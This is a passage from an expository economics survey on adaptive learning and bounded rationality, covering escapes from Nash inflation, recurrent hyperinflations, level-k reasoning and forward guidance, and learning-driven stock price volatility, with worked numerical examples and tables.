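Nothing in this economy ever changes, so people's suspicion of change is unfounded. Orphanides and Williams also tried a range of gains instead of estimating one. But the people in their model forecast well. In the main version, with θ = 0.6, their forecasts are only about 1 per cent worse than the best possible, and better than those of someone who gives all past data equal weight. The recommendation also holds with a New Keynesian inflation equation. *Inflation Targeting Under Imperfect Knowledge*, a later paper by Orphanides and Williams, uses an estimated model of the US economy and again finds that rules that do well under rational expectations can do very badly when people's knowledge is imperfect.

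### A government that is wrong about what it never tries

In that account of the 1970s, the public is learning and the central bank follows a fixed rule. Thomas Sargent's book *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999) reverses the roles. The public has rational expectations, and the government is the one that learns, using a mistaken model of unemployment. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, worked out the mathematics of Sargent's simulations. The economy obeys two equations:

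unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + shock

inflation = government's target + control error

Only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, an idea called the natural rate hypothesis. The public knows the target and expects it, so on average unemployment is 5 per cent whatever the target is. The government doesn't know that expectations matter. It believes in a Phillips curve, a stable trade-off in which

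unemployment = c + s × inflation + noise,

and it estimates c and s by regression. If it dislikes the squares of inflation and unemployment equally, its best target given these beliefs is −cs/(1 + s²).

Suppose the target has been 2 per cent for a long time. Whenever a control error pushes inflation a point higher, unemployment falls by a point, so the regression gives a slope of −1 and an intercept of 7. The government concludes that inflation of 3.5 per cent would reduce unemployment to 3.5 per cent, so it raises its target to that level. The public expects this, so unemployment stays at 5 and the next regression gives an intercept of 8.5. The target then rises to 4.25, to 4.63 and eventually to 5.

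There it stops. With a slope of −1 and an intercept of 10, the government predicts 5 per cent unemployment at 5 per cent inflation, which is what it sees. It is also right about the effect of small surprises. Its only mistake concerns zero inflation, where it predicts 10 per cent unemployment although the true figure is 5, and it never finds out because it never tries. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a state in which beliefs fit everything people observe but may be wrong about what they never observe. (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had reached the same high inflation rate in 1977 with a government that knows the true model but can't commit itself to low inflation.)

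### How chance shocks can bring inflation down

If its gain shrinks over time, the government learns the self-confirming equilibrium and stays there. With a constant gain, it sometimes escapes. In this example, the control errors and the unemployment shocks both have a typical size of 0.3.

An escape starts when, by chance, the two shocks have the same sign for several periods. Each surprise rise in inflation then comes with a shock that raises unemployment, and each surprise fall with one that lowers it. Surprise inflation of 0.3 would normally reduce unemployment by 0.3, but now the two effects cancel, and the government sees inflation move between 4.7 and 5.3 while unemployment stays at 5. When its estimated slope has flattened to −0.65, with an intercept of 8.25, inflation seems to reduce unemployment less than before, so the government lowers its inflation target to about 3.8.

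The cut produces much better evidence than the coincidence did. Inflation is now 1.2 points below its old average, four times the size of a typical control error, and unemployment is still about 5 percent because the public expected the cut. An observation this far from the others strongly affects the regression line, so the slope flattens further. The government cuts again, and the process speeds up until the slope and the inflation target are both close to zero.

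Low inflation doesn't last, because the government has learned too strong a version of the natural rate hypothesis. It now thinks that inflation never affects unemployment, when in fact surprise inflation does. With its target nearly constant again, it has only small control errors to learn from, and these reveal the short-run trade-off. As the government gives less weight to observations from the escape, its estimate of the slope moves back towards −1 and inflation climbs towards 5 per cent.

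The opposite coincidence makes the slope steeper and the target higher. But a higher target also leaves unemployment at 5, which flattens the estimated slope and lowers the target again. This is why escapes lead to low inflation. Cho and colleagues showed that, for small gains, almost all escapes follow the path that requires the least unusual shocks. Williams later corrected a step in their calculation for a richer model with lagged variables, but the results for the simple model still hold.

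Escapes need not be rare. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, an online lecture on this model, simulates 400 governments at each of several gains. The governments take an average of 77 periods to escape at a gain of 0.02, and about 400 periods at a gain of 0.005. In one long simulation at a gain of 0.02, the target averages about 2.5 per cent and is above 4 per cent only a tenth of the time. At that gain, the self-confirming equilibrium is a poor guide to the usual level of inflation, even though average beliefs always tend towards it.

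### Did the United States escape in this way?

Sargent argues that American governments of the 1960s and 1970s raised inflation because they believed in a Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and that they lowered it when the data of the 1970s changed their estimates. Ellison and Yates, in *Escaping Nash and Volatile Inflation*, extend this account to explain why inflation also became steadier. In their model, the government can respond to some unemployment shocks, and while it believes in the trade-off, it keeps varying inflation to offset them. After an escape, when it has lost that belief and inflation has fallen, it stops trying to offset the shocks, so inflation varies less.

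The account predicts that inflation will climb back, but US inflation did not return to its 1970s level in the three decades after the disinflation. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, governments escaped high inflation once and then kept it low. Sargent and Williams (2005), in *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, traced the difference in results to the government's prior assumptions about how the coefficients of its Phillips curve drift. Whether low inflation lasts therefore depends on an assumption that historians can't observe directly.

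The timing of the fall in US inflation also fits the escape explanation poorly. Ellison and Yates find that an escape is more likely when there are few shocks that policy can offset, because fewer shocks then work against the coincidence that triggers it. But QuantEcon points out that, in estimates for the United States, core inflation fell in 1980–82, when shocks were unusually large, and most of the decline in their size came a few years later.

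Policymakers also gave other reasons at the time. Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, said that year that inflation "feeds in part on itself" and that policy had to break the hold of inflationary expectations. His view is closer to the model of Orphanides and Williams, in which the public's beliefs are the problem. Sargent's government also learns only from its own regressions, whereas real officials could read economists such as Edmund Phelps, who had been writing about expectations since the 1960s. The model is more convincing as a demonstration that competent statistical work can keep a government in a bad policy than as an explanation of why such a policy ended.

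### Hyperinflations that keep coming back

Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Peru had hyperinflations in the 1980s that are hard to explain by government deficits alone. In Argentina, inflation reached 200 per cent a month in 1989. Yet the government raised about as much revenue from printing money late that year, when prices more than tripled in a quarter, as in the second quarter of 1984, when prices rose by around 60 per cent.

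In *Recurrent Hyperinflations and Learning*, Marcet and Nicolini (2003) try to explain four features of recurrent hyperinflations. Long periods of moderate inflation alternated with short explosions. Fixing the exchange rate stopped the explosions, but usually only temporarily. Within a country, inflation and revenue from printing money were only weakly related over time. Hyperinflation occurred only in countries where that revenue was high on average.

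Their model is a version of the money-printing economy described earlier, where people learn the low-inflation equilibrium unless they start out expecting more inflation than at the high one. With the same money demand as before, the factor by which prices rise each period in the two equilibria depends as follows on how much revenue the government needs:

| Revenue from printing | Low equilibrium | High equilibrium |
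|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 2.28 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.12 | 1.36 | 1.84 |

When the government needs more revenue, a smaller rise in expected inflation is enough to make prices explode. If two countries face similar shocks, hyperinflation may therefore occur only in the one with the larger deficit. Within a country, prices can explode without any further rise in the deficit, because expectations are driving them.

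In Marcet and Nicolini's model, the revenue the government needs from printing money varies randomly. A few periods of high need in a row can push expected inflation past the high-inflation equilibrium, after which inflation and expectations raise each other. When inflation exceeds what the government will tolerate, it fixes the exchange rate by buying or selling foreign reserves. This brings inflation down, and expectations follow. If the government hasn't cut its deficit, the economy remains vulnerable, and another run of high need starts the next hyperinflation. In practice, too, exchange-rate plans worked permanently only when governments also reduced their need to print money.

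Rational expectations can explain part of this. Sargent and Neil Wallace showed in 1987 that inflation can rise towards the high equilibrium simply because people correctly expect it to. But the table shows that this equilibrium is lower when deficits are larger, so the countries with the largest deficits should have the mildest hyperinflations. Theorists had to add a sunspot to make the explosions recur, and Marcet and Nicolini found that even then the explosions were far too small. The exchange-rate policy raises another problem. If people know that the government will step in at some level of inflation, no path beyond that level can be an equilibrium, so the explosion never starts. The threat of intervention alone should therefore have prevented hyperinflations that did happen.

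### Limits on how wrong people can be

An economist who could choose any learning rule could fit almost any history, which was one of the old complaints about adaptive expectations. Eusepi and Preston (2023), in *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning*, say the critical task of research on learning is to discipline these departures from rationality. Marcet and Nicolini did so by requiring people's forecasts to be good within the model.

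Both standard learning rules work poorly in a country with recurrent hyperinflations. Someone who averages all past inflation rates reacts too slowly when an explosion starts, and more slowly in each new one. Someone who uses a constant gain, giving each new forecast error the same weight, reacts to noise in quiet times. The people in the model therefore use the plain average while their forecast errors are small, and switch to a constant gain after a large error. This switch makes explosions more likely, and it is also a sensible response to them.

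Marcet and Nicolini proposed three tests of such a rule:

- *Asymptotic rationality*: in the very long run, people's mean squared forecast error is no larger than that of the best possible forecast.
- *Epsilon-delta rationality*: over a realistic period, here ten years, there is a high probability that their mean squared error comes within a small margin of the best possible.
- *Internal consistency*: given that everyone else uses a certain gain, no other gain would forecast much better.

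Internal consistency is the most direct answer to the complaint about free parameters, because the right gain depends on the environment. People in Argentina in the 1980s would have chosen a different gain from people in Switzerland, and they would choose again if policy changed. The economist is still free to choose the general form of the rule, but a rule that performs badly in the economy it helps to create fails the tests.

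The choice between rational expectations and learning matters less when beliefs cannot affect how much money the government prints. Marcet and Nicolini (2005) took the money supply as given and found that both assumptions explained the joint behaviour of money and prices very well.

### Forecasting with a variable missing

Asymptotic rationality rules out people who permanently leave a relevant variable out of their forecasts. Such people may be common, though, since nobody can track everything that affects a price. Evans notes that they can still settle into a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which they use the best-fitting version of a model that is too simple.

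The suppliers who track fuel but not fertiliser are an example. Let

price = 17.6 − 1.2 × expected price + 1.1 × fuel cost + 0.88 × fertiliser cost + shock,

with both costs measured from their normal levels. Suppose fertiliser costs are on average 0.5 higher for each unit by which fuel costs are higher. Suppliers regress the price on a constant and the fuel cost alone. If their fuel coefficient is φ, they will find an actual coefficient of

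1.1 − 1.2φ + 0.88 × 0.5,

where the last term is the part of the fertiliser effect that fuel picks up. Perceived and actual coefficients agree at φ = 1.54/2.2 = 0.7. With rational expectations, suppliers would use 0.5 for fuel and 0.4 for fertiliser.

The slope of the actual coefficient with respect to φ is still −1.2, so suppliers can learn the value of 0.7 by least squares. Their forecast errors are then unrelated to fuel costs, so their regression shows no sign of a problem. To discover their mistake, the suppliers would only have to look up the price of fertiliser, whereas Sargent's government would have to change its policy. Game theorists have a related idea, Berk–Nash equilibrium, for players who choose their actions using a wrong model.

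Ignoring fertiliser changes how the price responds to costs. When fertiliser alone becomes one unit more expensive, suppliers with rational expectations foresee a higher price and plant more, so the price rises by only 0.4. Suppliers who ignore fertiliser don't adjust their planting, and the price rises by 0.88. When fuel alone becomes one unit more expensive, they plant too much, and the price rises by 0.26 instead of the 0.5 it would rise under rational expectations.

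The mistaken rule also depends on policy. If the government stabilised fertiliser costs so that they no longer moved with fuel costs, the best-fitting fuel coefficient would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. An economist who treated the old coefficient as a fixed habit would make the error Lucas warned about, even though these suppliers never had rational expectations.

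## Announced policies when people reason only a few steps ahead

When a central bank promises for the first time to hold its interest rate near zero for years, people have little past data to learn from. The promise's effect on incomes and prices depends on how everyone responds, so people have to work out what others will do. Under rational expectations, they carry this reasoning through completely, but in experiments most people stop after a few steps.

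### A game about other people's guesses

Rosemarie Nagel studied this kind of reasoning in 1995 with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who have no idea what the others will do might expect an average of 50, so they pick 33. Players who expect the others to pick 33 pick 22, and those who think one step further pick 15. If everyone reasoned without limit, and knew that everyone else did too, they would all pick 0.

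Nagel's players averaged about 37 on their first try, and many picked numbers near 33 or 22. When the same group played again, their choices fell towards 0, so people who reason only a few steps ahead in a new game can still learn from its results.

In level-k models, level-0 players follow a simple starting rule, level-1 players choose the best response to that rule, and each higher level responds best to the level below it. A low level isn't necessarily a sign of limited ability. Anyone who picked 0 in Nagel's game lost, and a player who correctly expected the others to pick 33 was right to pick a number near 22.

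### How far a few rounds go

A policy announcement can be treated in the same way. Measure everything as a change from what people expected before the announcement, and let x be the direct effect of the policy while expectations stay as they were:

outcome = x + α × expected outcome

In the first round, people understand the policy but expect no change in the outcome, and the actual outcome is then x. In the second round they expect x, in the third they expect the outcome of the second, and so on.

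| Rounds of reasoning | Outcome if α = 0.8 | Outcome if α = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x |
| 2 | 1.8x | 0.2x |
| 3 | 2.44x | 0.84x |
| 4 | 2.95x | 0.33x |
| Rational expectations | 5x | 0.56x |

When α is 0.8, most of the rational expectations effect comes from people responding to each other. After k rounds of reasoning, the share of the full effect reached is 1 − α^k, which is 49 per cent after three rounds and doesn't reach 90 per cent until the eleventh.

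When α is negative, as in the crop market, the outcome swings from side to side. Suppose a government announces that it will buy part of the next crop. Suppliers who stop after one round plant as usual, so the price rises by the full x, and the policy has a larger effect than under rational expectations. If they go one round further, the price rises by only 0.2x. (With α below −1 the swings would grow, and the equilibrium would not be eductively stable.)

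### Why distant promises are so powerful

Forward guidance is a central bank's announcement about its future interest rates. Central banks relied on it heavily after 2008, when they could not cut their current rates any further. The New Keynesian model predicts that it works remarkably well.

Suppose first that prices never change, so that the real and nominal interest rates are the same. Measured from normal levels, the spending equation is then

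output now = output expected next quarter − s × interest rate.

If the central bank promises to cut its interest rate by one percentage point for a single quarter, five years from now, output in that quarter will be s per cent above normal. In the quarter before, the interest rate is still normal, but people expect output to be s per cent higher next quarter, so they already spend s per cent more. The same argument applies to the quarter before that, and so on back to the present. The promise therefore raises output today by exactly as much as an immediate cut would, even if the promised cut is a thousand quarters away.

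If prices can change, a promised cut raises output today by more the further away it is. This example uses the earlier values s = 1, κ = 0.1 and β = 0.99, with all rates per quarter, and the bank keeps its nominal rate unchanged until the cut. An immediate cut raises output by 1 per cent and inflation by 0.1 points. In the quarter before the cut, people expect that inflation, so the real interest rate is already lower and output is up by 1.1 per cent. The extra output raises inflation further, which raises spending in the quarter before that. A cut promised a year ahead raises output today by 2.1 per cent, and one promised two years ahead raises it by 7.1 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a cut promised for five years from now would almost quadruple output today.

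Economists call this the forward guidance puzzle. Farhi and Werning (2019), in *Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets*, trace it to the way people's spending affects everyone else's income. A household that expects no change in its income responds somewhat less to a distant rate cut than to an immediate one. But if all households spend more from now until the cut, all their incomes rise throughout, and a more distant cut means a longer boom. With fixed prices, the larger rise in income exactly makes up for the weaker direct response.

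To respond this strongly, people must foresee what everyone else will do in every quarter until the cut. Economists have proposed several ways to model people with less foresight, and these relax different parts of the standard assumption.

### Are low interest rates deflationary?

García-Schmidt and Woodford (2019), in *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?*, let people stop reasoning before they reach the equilibrium. The people in their model know how the economy works, believe the central bank, and make the best decisions they can given their forecasts. They start from a guess about the future, work out what would happen if everybody acted on it, and move the guess towards the answer. In the simple equation above, if e is the average expectation, it changes according to

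de/dn = x + αe − e,

where n measures how far people have taken their reflection. The resulting outcome is called a reflective equilibrium.

García-Schmidt and Woodford show that this is equivalent to a population in which people stop after different numbers of revisions, with an average of n. The mixture removes the swings because some people overshoot while others undershoot. With α = −1.2 and an average of two revisions, the outcome is 0.46x, close to the rational expectations value of 0.45x. With α = 0.8, it is 2.3x, compared with 5x under rational expectations. The equation is the same as the one for E-stability, so reflection converges whenever α is below 1.

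Whether people reach the rational expectations equilibrium depends on the policy. If the central bank follows a Taylor rule that satisfies the Taylor principle, people who keep reasoning converge to that equilibrium from any reasonably well-behaved first guess. This is another answer to Cochrane's question of why that equilibrium should be chosen over the explosive ones.

If the bank promises to fix its rate forever, reflection does not converge. In the earlier example of a peg raised from 2 to 3 per cent, inflation is 0.9 per cent if people still expect 1 per cent. If people foresee this, inflation is 0.79 per cent, and a third round of reasoning lowers it to 0.67 per cent. Each round moves inflation further from the 2 per cent that neo-Fisherians predict. If the bank instead lowers its rate to 1 per cent, the three rounds give inflation of 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33 per cent.

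García-Schmidt and Woodford conclude that a promise of low interest rates raises output and inflation, however long the promise lasts. But the effect of a long promise is likely to be much smaller than under rational expectations. Their model doesn't determine exactly how much smaller, because that depends on n and on people's first guess, so a central bank can rely only on the direction of the effect.

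### Households that stop early and cannot borrow

Farhi and Werning use level-k reasoning in its original form, in which everyone stops after the same number of rounds of reasoning. At level 1, households know the new path of interest rates but expect the same incomes as before the announcement, which removes the feedback through income. With fixed prices, the direct response that remains to a rate cut τ years away is e^(−rτ) times the response to an immediate one, where r is the interest rate. If r is 2 per cent, a cut four years away still has 92 per cent of the effect of an immediate cut.

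That direct response fades much faster if households sometimes hit borrowing limits. A household that expects to hit its limit in two years has little reason to react to interest rates after that. If households hit their limits at a rate of 15 per cent a year, the level-1 effect becomes e^(−(0.02 + 0.15)τ), or 51 per cent when τ is four years.

Under rational expectations, the same borrowing limits would change nothing in Farhi and Werning's main case. Households with limited access to credit respond less to distant interest rates, but they also spend more of any extra income, and the two effects cancel. Level-1 households don't foresee the extra income, so nothing offsets their weaker response to interest rates. The two frictions therefore have a much larger effect together than separately.

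The result depends heavily on people stopping after one round of reasoning (level 1). According to Farhi and Werning's formula, a second round raises the effect at four years from 51 to 85 per cent. In their larger simulated model, outcomes are also close to rational expectations from level 2 onwards. They argue that level 1 may be realistic for households facing an unusual announcement, even if professional traders think further ahead.

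Their main case also assumes that income risk and access to credit are the same in booms and slumps. If recessions instead make jobs riskier and credit scarcer, borrowing limits make forward guidance stronger under rational expectations. This worsens the puzzle and makes limited reasoning matter even more.

### Seeing the distant future dimly

*A Behavioral New Keynesian Model* (Gabaix, 2020) modifies how people forecast the future instead of how they reason about each other. People in the model know the economy's normal state but underestimate future departures from it, which is called cognitive discounting. If the rational forecast is that interest rates will be one point below normal in k quarters, they expect rates to be 0.85^k points below normal. Unlike level-1 households, they also underestimate the announced changes in interest rates themselves.

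In the spending equation, a factor M = 0.85 now multiplies next quarter's expected output. With fixed prices, a rate cut k quarters away therefore has 0.85^k times the effect of an immediate one:

| Quarters until the cut | Share of the effect of an immediate cut |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 12 | 14% |
| 16 | 7% |
| 20 | 4% |

The decay is slower if prices can change, because some of the feedback through inflation remains. Gabaix assumes that spending responds weakly to interest rates (s = 0.2), that κ is 0.11, and that firms discount future inflation by an extra factor of 0.8. With these values, a cut promised five years ahead has about 35 per cent of the effect of an immediate one, compared with almost ten times the effect under rational expectations. But with the values s = 1 and κ = 0.1 used earlier, the same discounting still gives the promised cut 13 times the effect of an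 immediate one. Cognitive discounting solves the puzzle only if it outweighs the feedback between spending and inflation.

If the bank fixes its interest rate permanently, the model still has only one non-explosive equilibrium under the same condition, that discounting is strong enough. In a version where trend inflation can change, a permanently higher interest rate first lowers inflation and eventually raises it. Gabaix therefore agrees with the neo-Fisherians about the long run, but García-Schmidt and Woodford do not.

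The right value of M is uncertain. Gabaix cites an estimate of 0.65 for the spending equation, with a standard error of 0.15, and chooses the more cautious value of 0.85. M is also hard to measure, because data on output alone may not distinguish strong discounting with large shocks from weak discounting with small ones. Moll raises another difficulty, which is that the model first calculates rational forecasts and then shrinks them to obtain people's forecasts.

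Pfäuti and Seyrich (2022), in *A Behavioral Heterogeneous Agent New Keynesian Model*, combine cognitive discounting with differences between households. Changes in current interest rates have larger effects in their model than in the standard one, because they work through people's incomes, but the forward guidance puzzle disappears. A model can therefore reduce the effect of promises about distant interest rates without making monetary policy weaker in general.

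### Doubting whether others have heard

Angeletos and Lian (2018), in *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge*, keep rational expectations but drop the assumption that a policy announcement is common knowledge. In the standard model, everyone hears the announcement, knows that everyone else has heard it, knows that everyone else knows this, and so on. In their model, people may be unsure whether others have heard it or paid attention.

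The simple equation with α = 0.8 shows what such doubts can do. Suppose a quarter of the population misses the announcement and carries on as before, and everyone who hears it knows this. Call the response of each person who heard it a. The average response is then 0.75a, so

a = x + 0.8 × 0.75a,

which gives a = 2.5x. With common knowledge it would be 5x. The average outcome is 0.75 × 2.5x, or 1.875x, which is exactly what the people who heard the announcement expect. They make no mistake and they reason without limit. They respond less because they correctly expect less from others.

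Doubts about whether others have heard an announcement matter more when the promised policy is further away, because each additional quarter adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs. To forecast income next quarter, people must forecast what others will then expect about the quarter after that. Using textbook values for the New Keynesian model, Angeletos and Lian find that if people think there is a 25 per cent chance that any other person hasn't heard, forward guidance loses about 90 per cent of its power at a horizon of five years. If 15 per cent of firms change their prices each quarter instead of a third, the loss is about 70 per cent. These figures compare the change in output with the change in the interest rates that people expect, so they don't depend on people disbelieving the central bank.

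Doubts of this kind also change the advice on government spending at the zero lower bound. In the standard model, a stimulus of a given size raises output today by more if the government announces it now and spends the money later, because the feedback between spending and inflation has more time to build up. People's doubts about each other weaken a later stimulus more than an early one, so early spending becomes the better choice if the doubts are large enough.

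Angeletos and Lian's model matters for how economists interpret a failed prediction. The standard forecast for forward guidance assumes that people have rational expectations, and that they all have the same information and know that they do. If output responds much less than predicted, either assumption may be wrong. Economists who want to reject rational expectations because of the forward guidance puzzle therefore need more evidence, such as proof that people make errors they could have avoided with the information they had.

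Negative feedback is one way to tell the explanations apart. With α = −0.8 and the same 25 per cent doubt about others, each person who hears the news responds by 0.63x, a mild overreaction compared with the 0.56x under common knowledge. In the level-k model, by contrast, an extra round of reasoning can turn a large overreaction into a large underreaction.

### How many steps people take, and how they respond to central banks

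Laboratory evidence for limited reasoning is strong. Farhi and Werning report that almost all estimates put people between levels 0 and 3 when they play a new game after being told its rules. Field studies and experiments that track players' eyes and pupils put the level at 2 or below. In a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed to make this kind of reasoning easy, the average level was 2.2, and few if any players went beyond 3.

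Applying these numbers to a whole economy is harder. Farhi and Werning argue that the games are much simpler than forecasting national income, so people probably take fewer steps when forecasting. But experiments have also found that players reason further when the stakes are higher or when they think their opponents are cleverer, so k is not a fixed trait. An economist who chooses k to fit one announcement can't assume that it will be the same for the next.

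The effects of actual announcements are difficult to measure because central banks usually promise low rates in response to economic conditions. *The effect of central bank credibility on forward guidance* quotes the Federal Reserve's December 2008 statement that "weak economic conditions are likely to warrant exceptionally low levels" of its interest rate for some time. This could be read as a promise of stimulus or as a forecast of a long slump. Jeffrey Campbell and colleagues found in 2012 that when Fed announcements lowered expected future interest rates, private forecasters tended to raise their unemployment forecasts. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson have since argued that the Fed and the forecasters were both reacting to the same economic news. Under either interpretation, a weak response to an announcement does not necessarily mean that people reasoned badly about it.

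Randomised experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who receives which information. Olivier Coibion and colleagues gave more than 25,000 Americans different facts about past, current and future interest rates and inflation. Information about interest rates now and in the next year strongly affected people's expectations, but adding information about later years had no further effect. This is hard to reconcile with the standard model, in which a promise about later years should matter at least as much. The result fits cognitive discounting well, but it could also arise if households expect to hit a borrowing limit or doubt that others are paying attention.

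Farhi and Werning doubt that a lack of information explains why forward guidance is weak, because the press covers these announcements widely and long-term interest rates react to them at once. Angeletos and Lian reply that hearing the news doesn't make people sure that others have heard it. They also point out that people's forecasts usually underreact to a shock at first and then catch up, as one would expect if information spreads gradually. In the level-k and cognitive discounting models, the underreaction doesn't fade. This is evidence against using those models for events that people experience repeatedly. It is weaker evidence against using level-k for a policy that is new to everyone, since Nagel's players also changed their guesses once they had seen the results.

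## Stock prices when investors learn from past prices

A share's value depends partly on what someone else will pay for it later, so shareholders, like the players in the guessing game, have to forecast what others will do. They have a long record of past prices to learn from, unlike the audience of a new policy announcement. Adam, Marcet and Nicolini (2016), in *Stock Market Volatility and Learning*, showed that when investors use this record to forecast how fast prices will rise, a textbook stock market model generates booms and crashes much like those in US data, though it generates none with rational expectations.

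### The rational expectations benchmark

Suppose for now that investors care only about average returns and not about risk. A share then sells for

price = δ × (expected price + expected dividend),

where both expectations are for next quarter. The discount factor δ, here 0.99, is what investors will pay today for one dollar next quarter. Under rational expectations, they know that next quarter's price will obey the same equation, and so will every price after it. Substituting each price into the one before leaves only dividends:

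price = δ × dividend expected in one quarter + δ² × dividend expected in two quarters + …

(This leaves out bubbles, in which the price rises forever just fast enough to justify itself.) If dividends grow on average by a factor a each quarter, the sum gives

price/dividend = δa/(1 − δa).

With growth of 0.5 per cent a quarter (a = 1.005), the price-dividend ratio is 197 in every quarter. Prices therefore vary only about as much as dividends. Risk aversion changes the ratio, but the ratio is still constant in the basic model.

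US stock prices behaved very differently between 1927 and 2012, which Adam and colleagues study. The ratio of prices to quarterly dividends averaged 124, but it was below 30 in 1932 and close to 350 in 2000. It moved slowly, with a correlation of 0.97 between one quarter and the next. Stock returns were almost four times as volatile as dividend growth. The ratio also helped predict returns over long periods. When it was one standard deviation above its average, the return on stocks relative to bonds tended to be about 26 percentage points lower over the next five years.

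Stocks also returned an average of 2.1 percentage points more per quarter than bonds. Economists call this gap the equity premium, and the basic model can't explain its size even if investors are extremely averse to risk.

### Learning about dividends

Investors may not know how fast dividends grow. Allan Timmermann showed in 1993 that if they estimate the growth rate from past data, prices become more volatile than dividends and returns become partly predictable. Suppose investors average ten years of past growth rates, and dividend growth in one quarter is 3 percentage points above their forecast. Their estimate of quarterly growth rises by 0.07 points, and the price–dividend ratio jumps from 197 to about 230. As later dividends correct the estimate, the ratio falls again, so returns after the jump are low.

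With 85 years of data, the same surprise raises the ratio only to about 200. Dividends don't respond to what investors believe, so the estimate keeps moving towards the true value as data accumulate. According to Adam and colleagues, this is why learning about dividends alone usually adds only limited volatility when investors have standard preferences.

Models of this kind are also fragile. At a quarterly discount factor of 0.99, the sum of discounted dividends is infinite if dividends grow by more than about 1 per cent a quarter forever. Klaus Adam and Stefan Nagel (2022), in *Expectations Data in Asset Pricing*, point out that if investors attach even a tiny probability to such growth, the price they should pay is infinite too. Theorists avoid the problem by restricting what investors can believe, but the model's predictions may then depend on the restriction.

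### Learning about the growth of prices

Now suppose investors know how dividends behave but are unsure how prices behave. They expect the price to grow by a factor β, so the price they expect next quarter is β times today's. Putting this into the first equation gives

price = δβ × price + δa × dividend,

and therefore

price/dividend = δa/(1 − δβ),

as long as δβ is below 1. If β equals a, this is the rational expectations ratio of 197. If investors raise β from 1.005 to 1.007, the ratio rises to 324, because the denominator is so close to zero. An extra 0.2 percentage points of expected growth a quarter makes shares about 65 per cent more expensive.

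A rise in expected dividend growth would have almost the same immediate effect as an equal rise in expected price growth. But when investors become more optimistic about prices, their own buying raises prices, which then seems to confirm their optimism.

The table shows the effect of one piece of good news. Dividends grow by 3.5 per cent in the first quarter and by the usual 0.5 per cent in every later quarter. After each quarter, investors correct their forecast of price growth by 0.4 per cent of the latest error, a constant gain of 0.004.

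| Quarter | Expected price growth (%) | Price–dividend ratio | Actual price growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 197 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 202 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.536 | 212 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 221 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.560 | 223 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.533 | 211 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 0.518 | 204 | 0.4 |

In the second quarter the good news is over, but investors' slightly higher forecast pushes the price up by another 2.9 per cent. They have underestimated price growth again, so they raise their forecast again, which creates the model's momentum. Each revision is smaller than the last, and by quarter 16 the price-dividend ratio has stopped rising. The price now grows only as fast as dividends, at 0.5 per cent, while investors expect 0.56 per cent, so they lower their forecast. This slows price growth further, and the ratio drifts down for more than a decade. At its peak, the price is about 17 per cent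 higher than it would have been without the news, compared with 3 per cent under rational expectations.

If the gain were above about 0.005, the first revisions would grow instead of shrinking, and the formula would not keep β below 1/δ. In their empirical work, Adam and colleagues therefore assume that investors revise their beliefs upwards more cautiously when the price–dividend ratio is very high.

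How much volatility learning adds depends heavily on what investors try to learn about prices. In a 1996 paper, Timmermann let them use dividends to forecast the level of the price, and this added little volatility. To see why, suppose in the same example that investors believe the price is always 217 times the dividend instead of 197. The actual ratio is then 216.9, so close to their belief that they revise it very slowly. But the price never exceeds their forecast, so they have no reason to become still more optimistic.

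### Why investors cannot work out the price

Adam and Marcet (2011), in *Internal rationality, imperfect market knowledge and asset prices*, argue that understanding dividends and behaving optimally isn't enough for investors to calculate what a share is worth. Next quarter's price depends on what buyers will then expect about later dividends and prices, and those later prices depend on what the next buyers will expect. Investors can replace all of this with a sum of dividends only if their beliefs and preferences are common knowledge. Adam and Marcet call investors internally rational if they hold consistent beliefs about everything outside their control and make the best decisions given those beliefs. Such investors can still be wrong about how the market sets prices.

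The simplest reading of the formula above is an exception. An investor who doesn't care about risk, and who is certain to be among those setting the price in every future quarter, can apply the first equation to each quarter in turn and get the discounted sum of dividends without knowing anything about other people. The formula with β therefore applies only if investors are averse to risk or might sometimes be unable to buy or sell as much as they want. Adam and colleagues assume risk aversion in the model they estimate.

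Investors' price beliefs are consistent with their own plans only if they expect to buy or sell, at some point, as many shares as they are allowed to. Yet nobody ever trades in the model, because all investors are identical.

### How well the model fits US prices

Adam and colleagues set risk aversion in advance and estimated the discount factor, the gain, and the average and volatility of dividend growth. They simulated the model many times and chose the values that brought its statistics closest to the US ones. The estimated gains were about 0.007 with moderate risk aversion.

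| | US data | Risk aversion 5, bond return included | Risk aversion 3, bond return left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price–dividend ratio | 124 | 123 | 111 |
| Standard deviation of the ratio | 62 | 68 | 39 |
| Volatility of quarterly stock returns | 11.4% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| Share of variation in five-year returns that the ratio explains | 21% | 21% | 23% |
| Average quarterly stock return | 2.25% | 1.27% | 1.51% |
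| Average quarterly bond return | 0.15% | 0.39% | 1.30% |
| p-value of the joint test | | 0.0% | 7.1% |

With risk aversion of 5, the model reproduces the volatility of prices and the predictability of returns almost exactly. But a joint test of whether all the mismatches together could be due to chance firmly rejects it. The model passes the joint test at the usual 5 per cent level only if risk aversion is 3 and the test excludes the return on bonds. That version produces less than half the volatility of actual stock returns and about a tenth of the actual equity premium. The claim that learning explains stock market volatility therefore rests mainly on the version with risk aversion of 5, which matches the individual statistics but fails the joint test.

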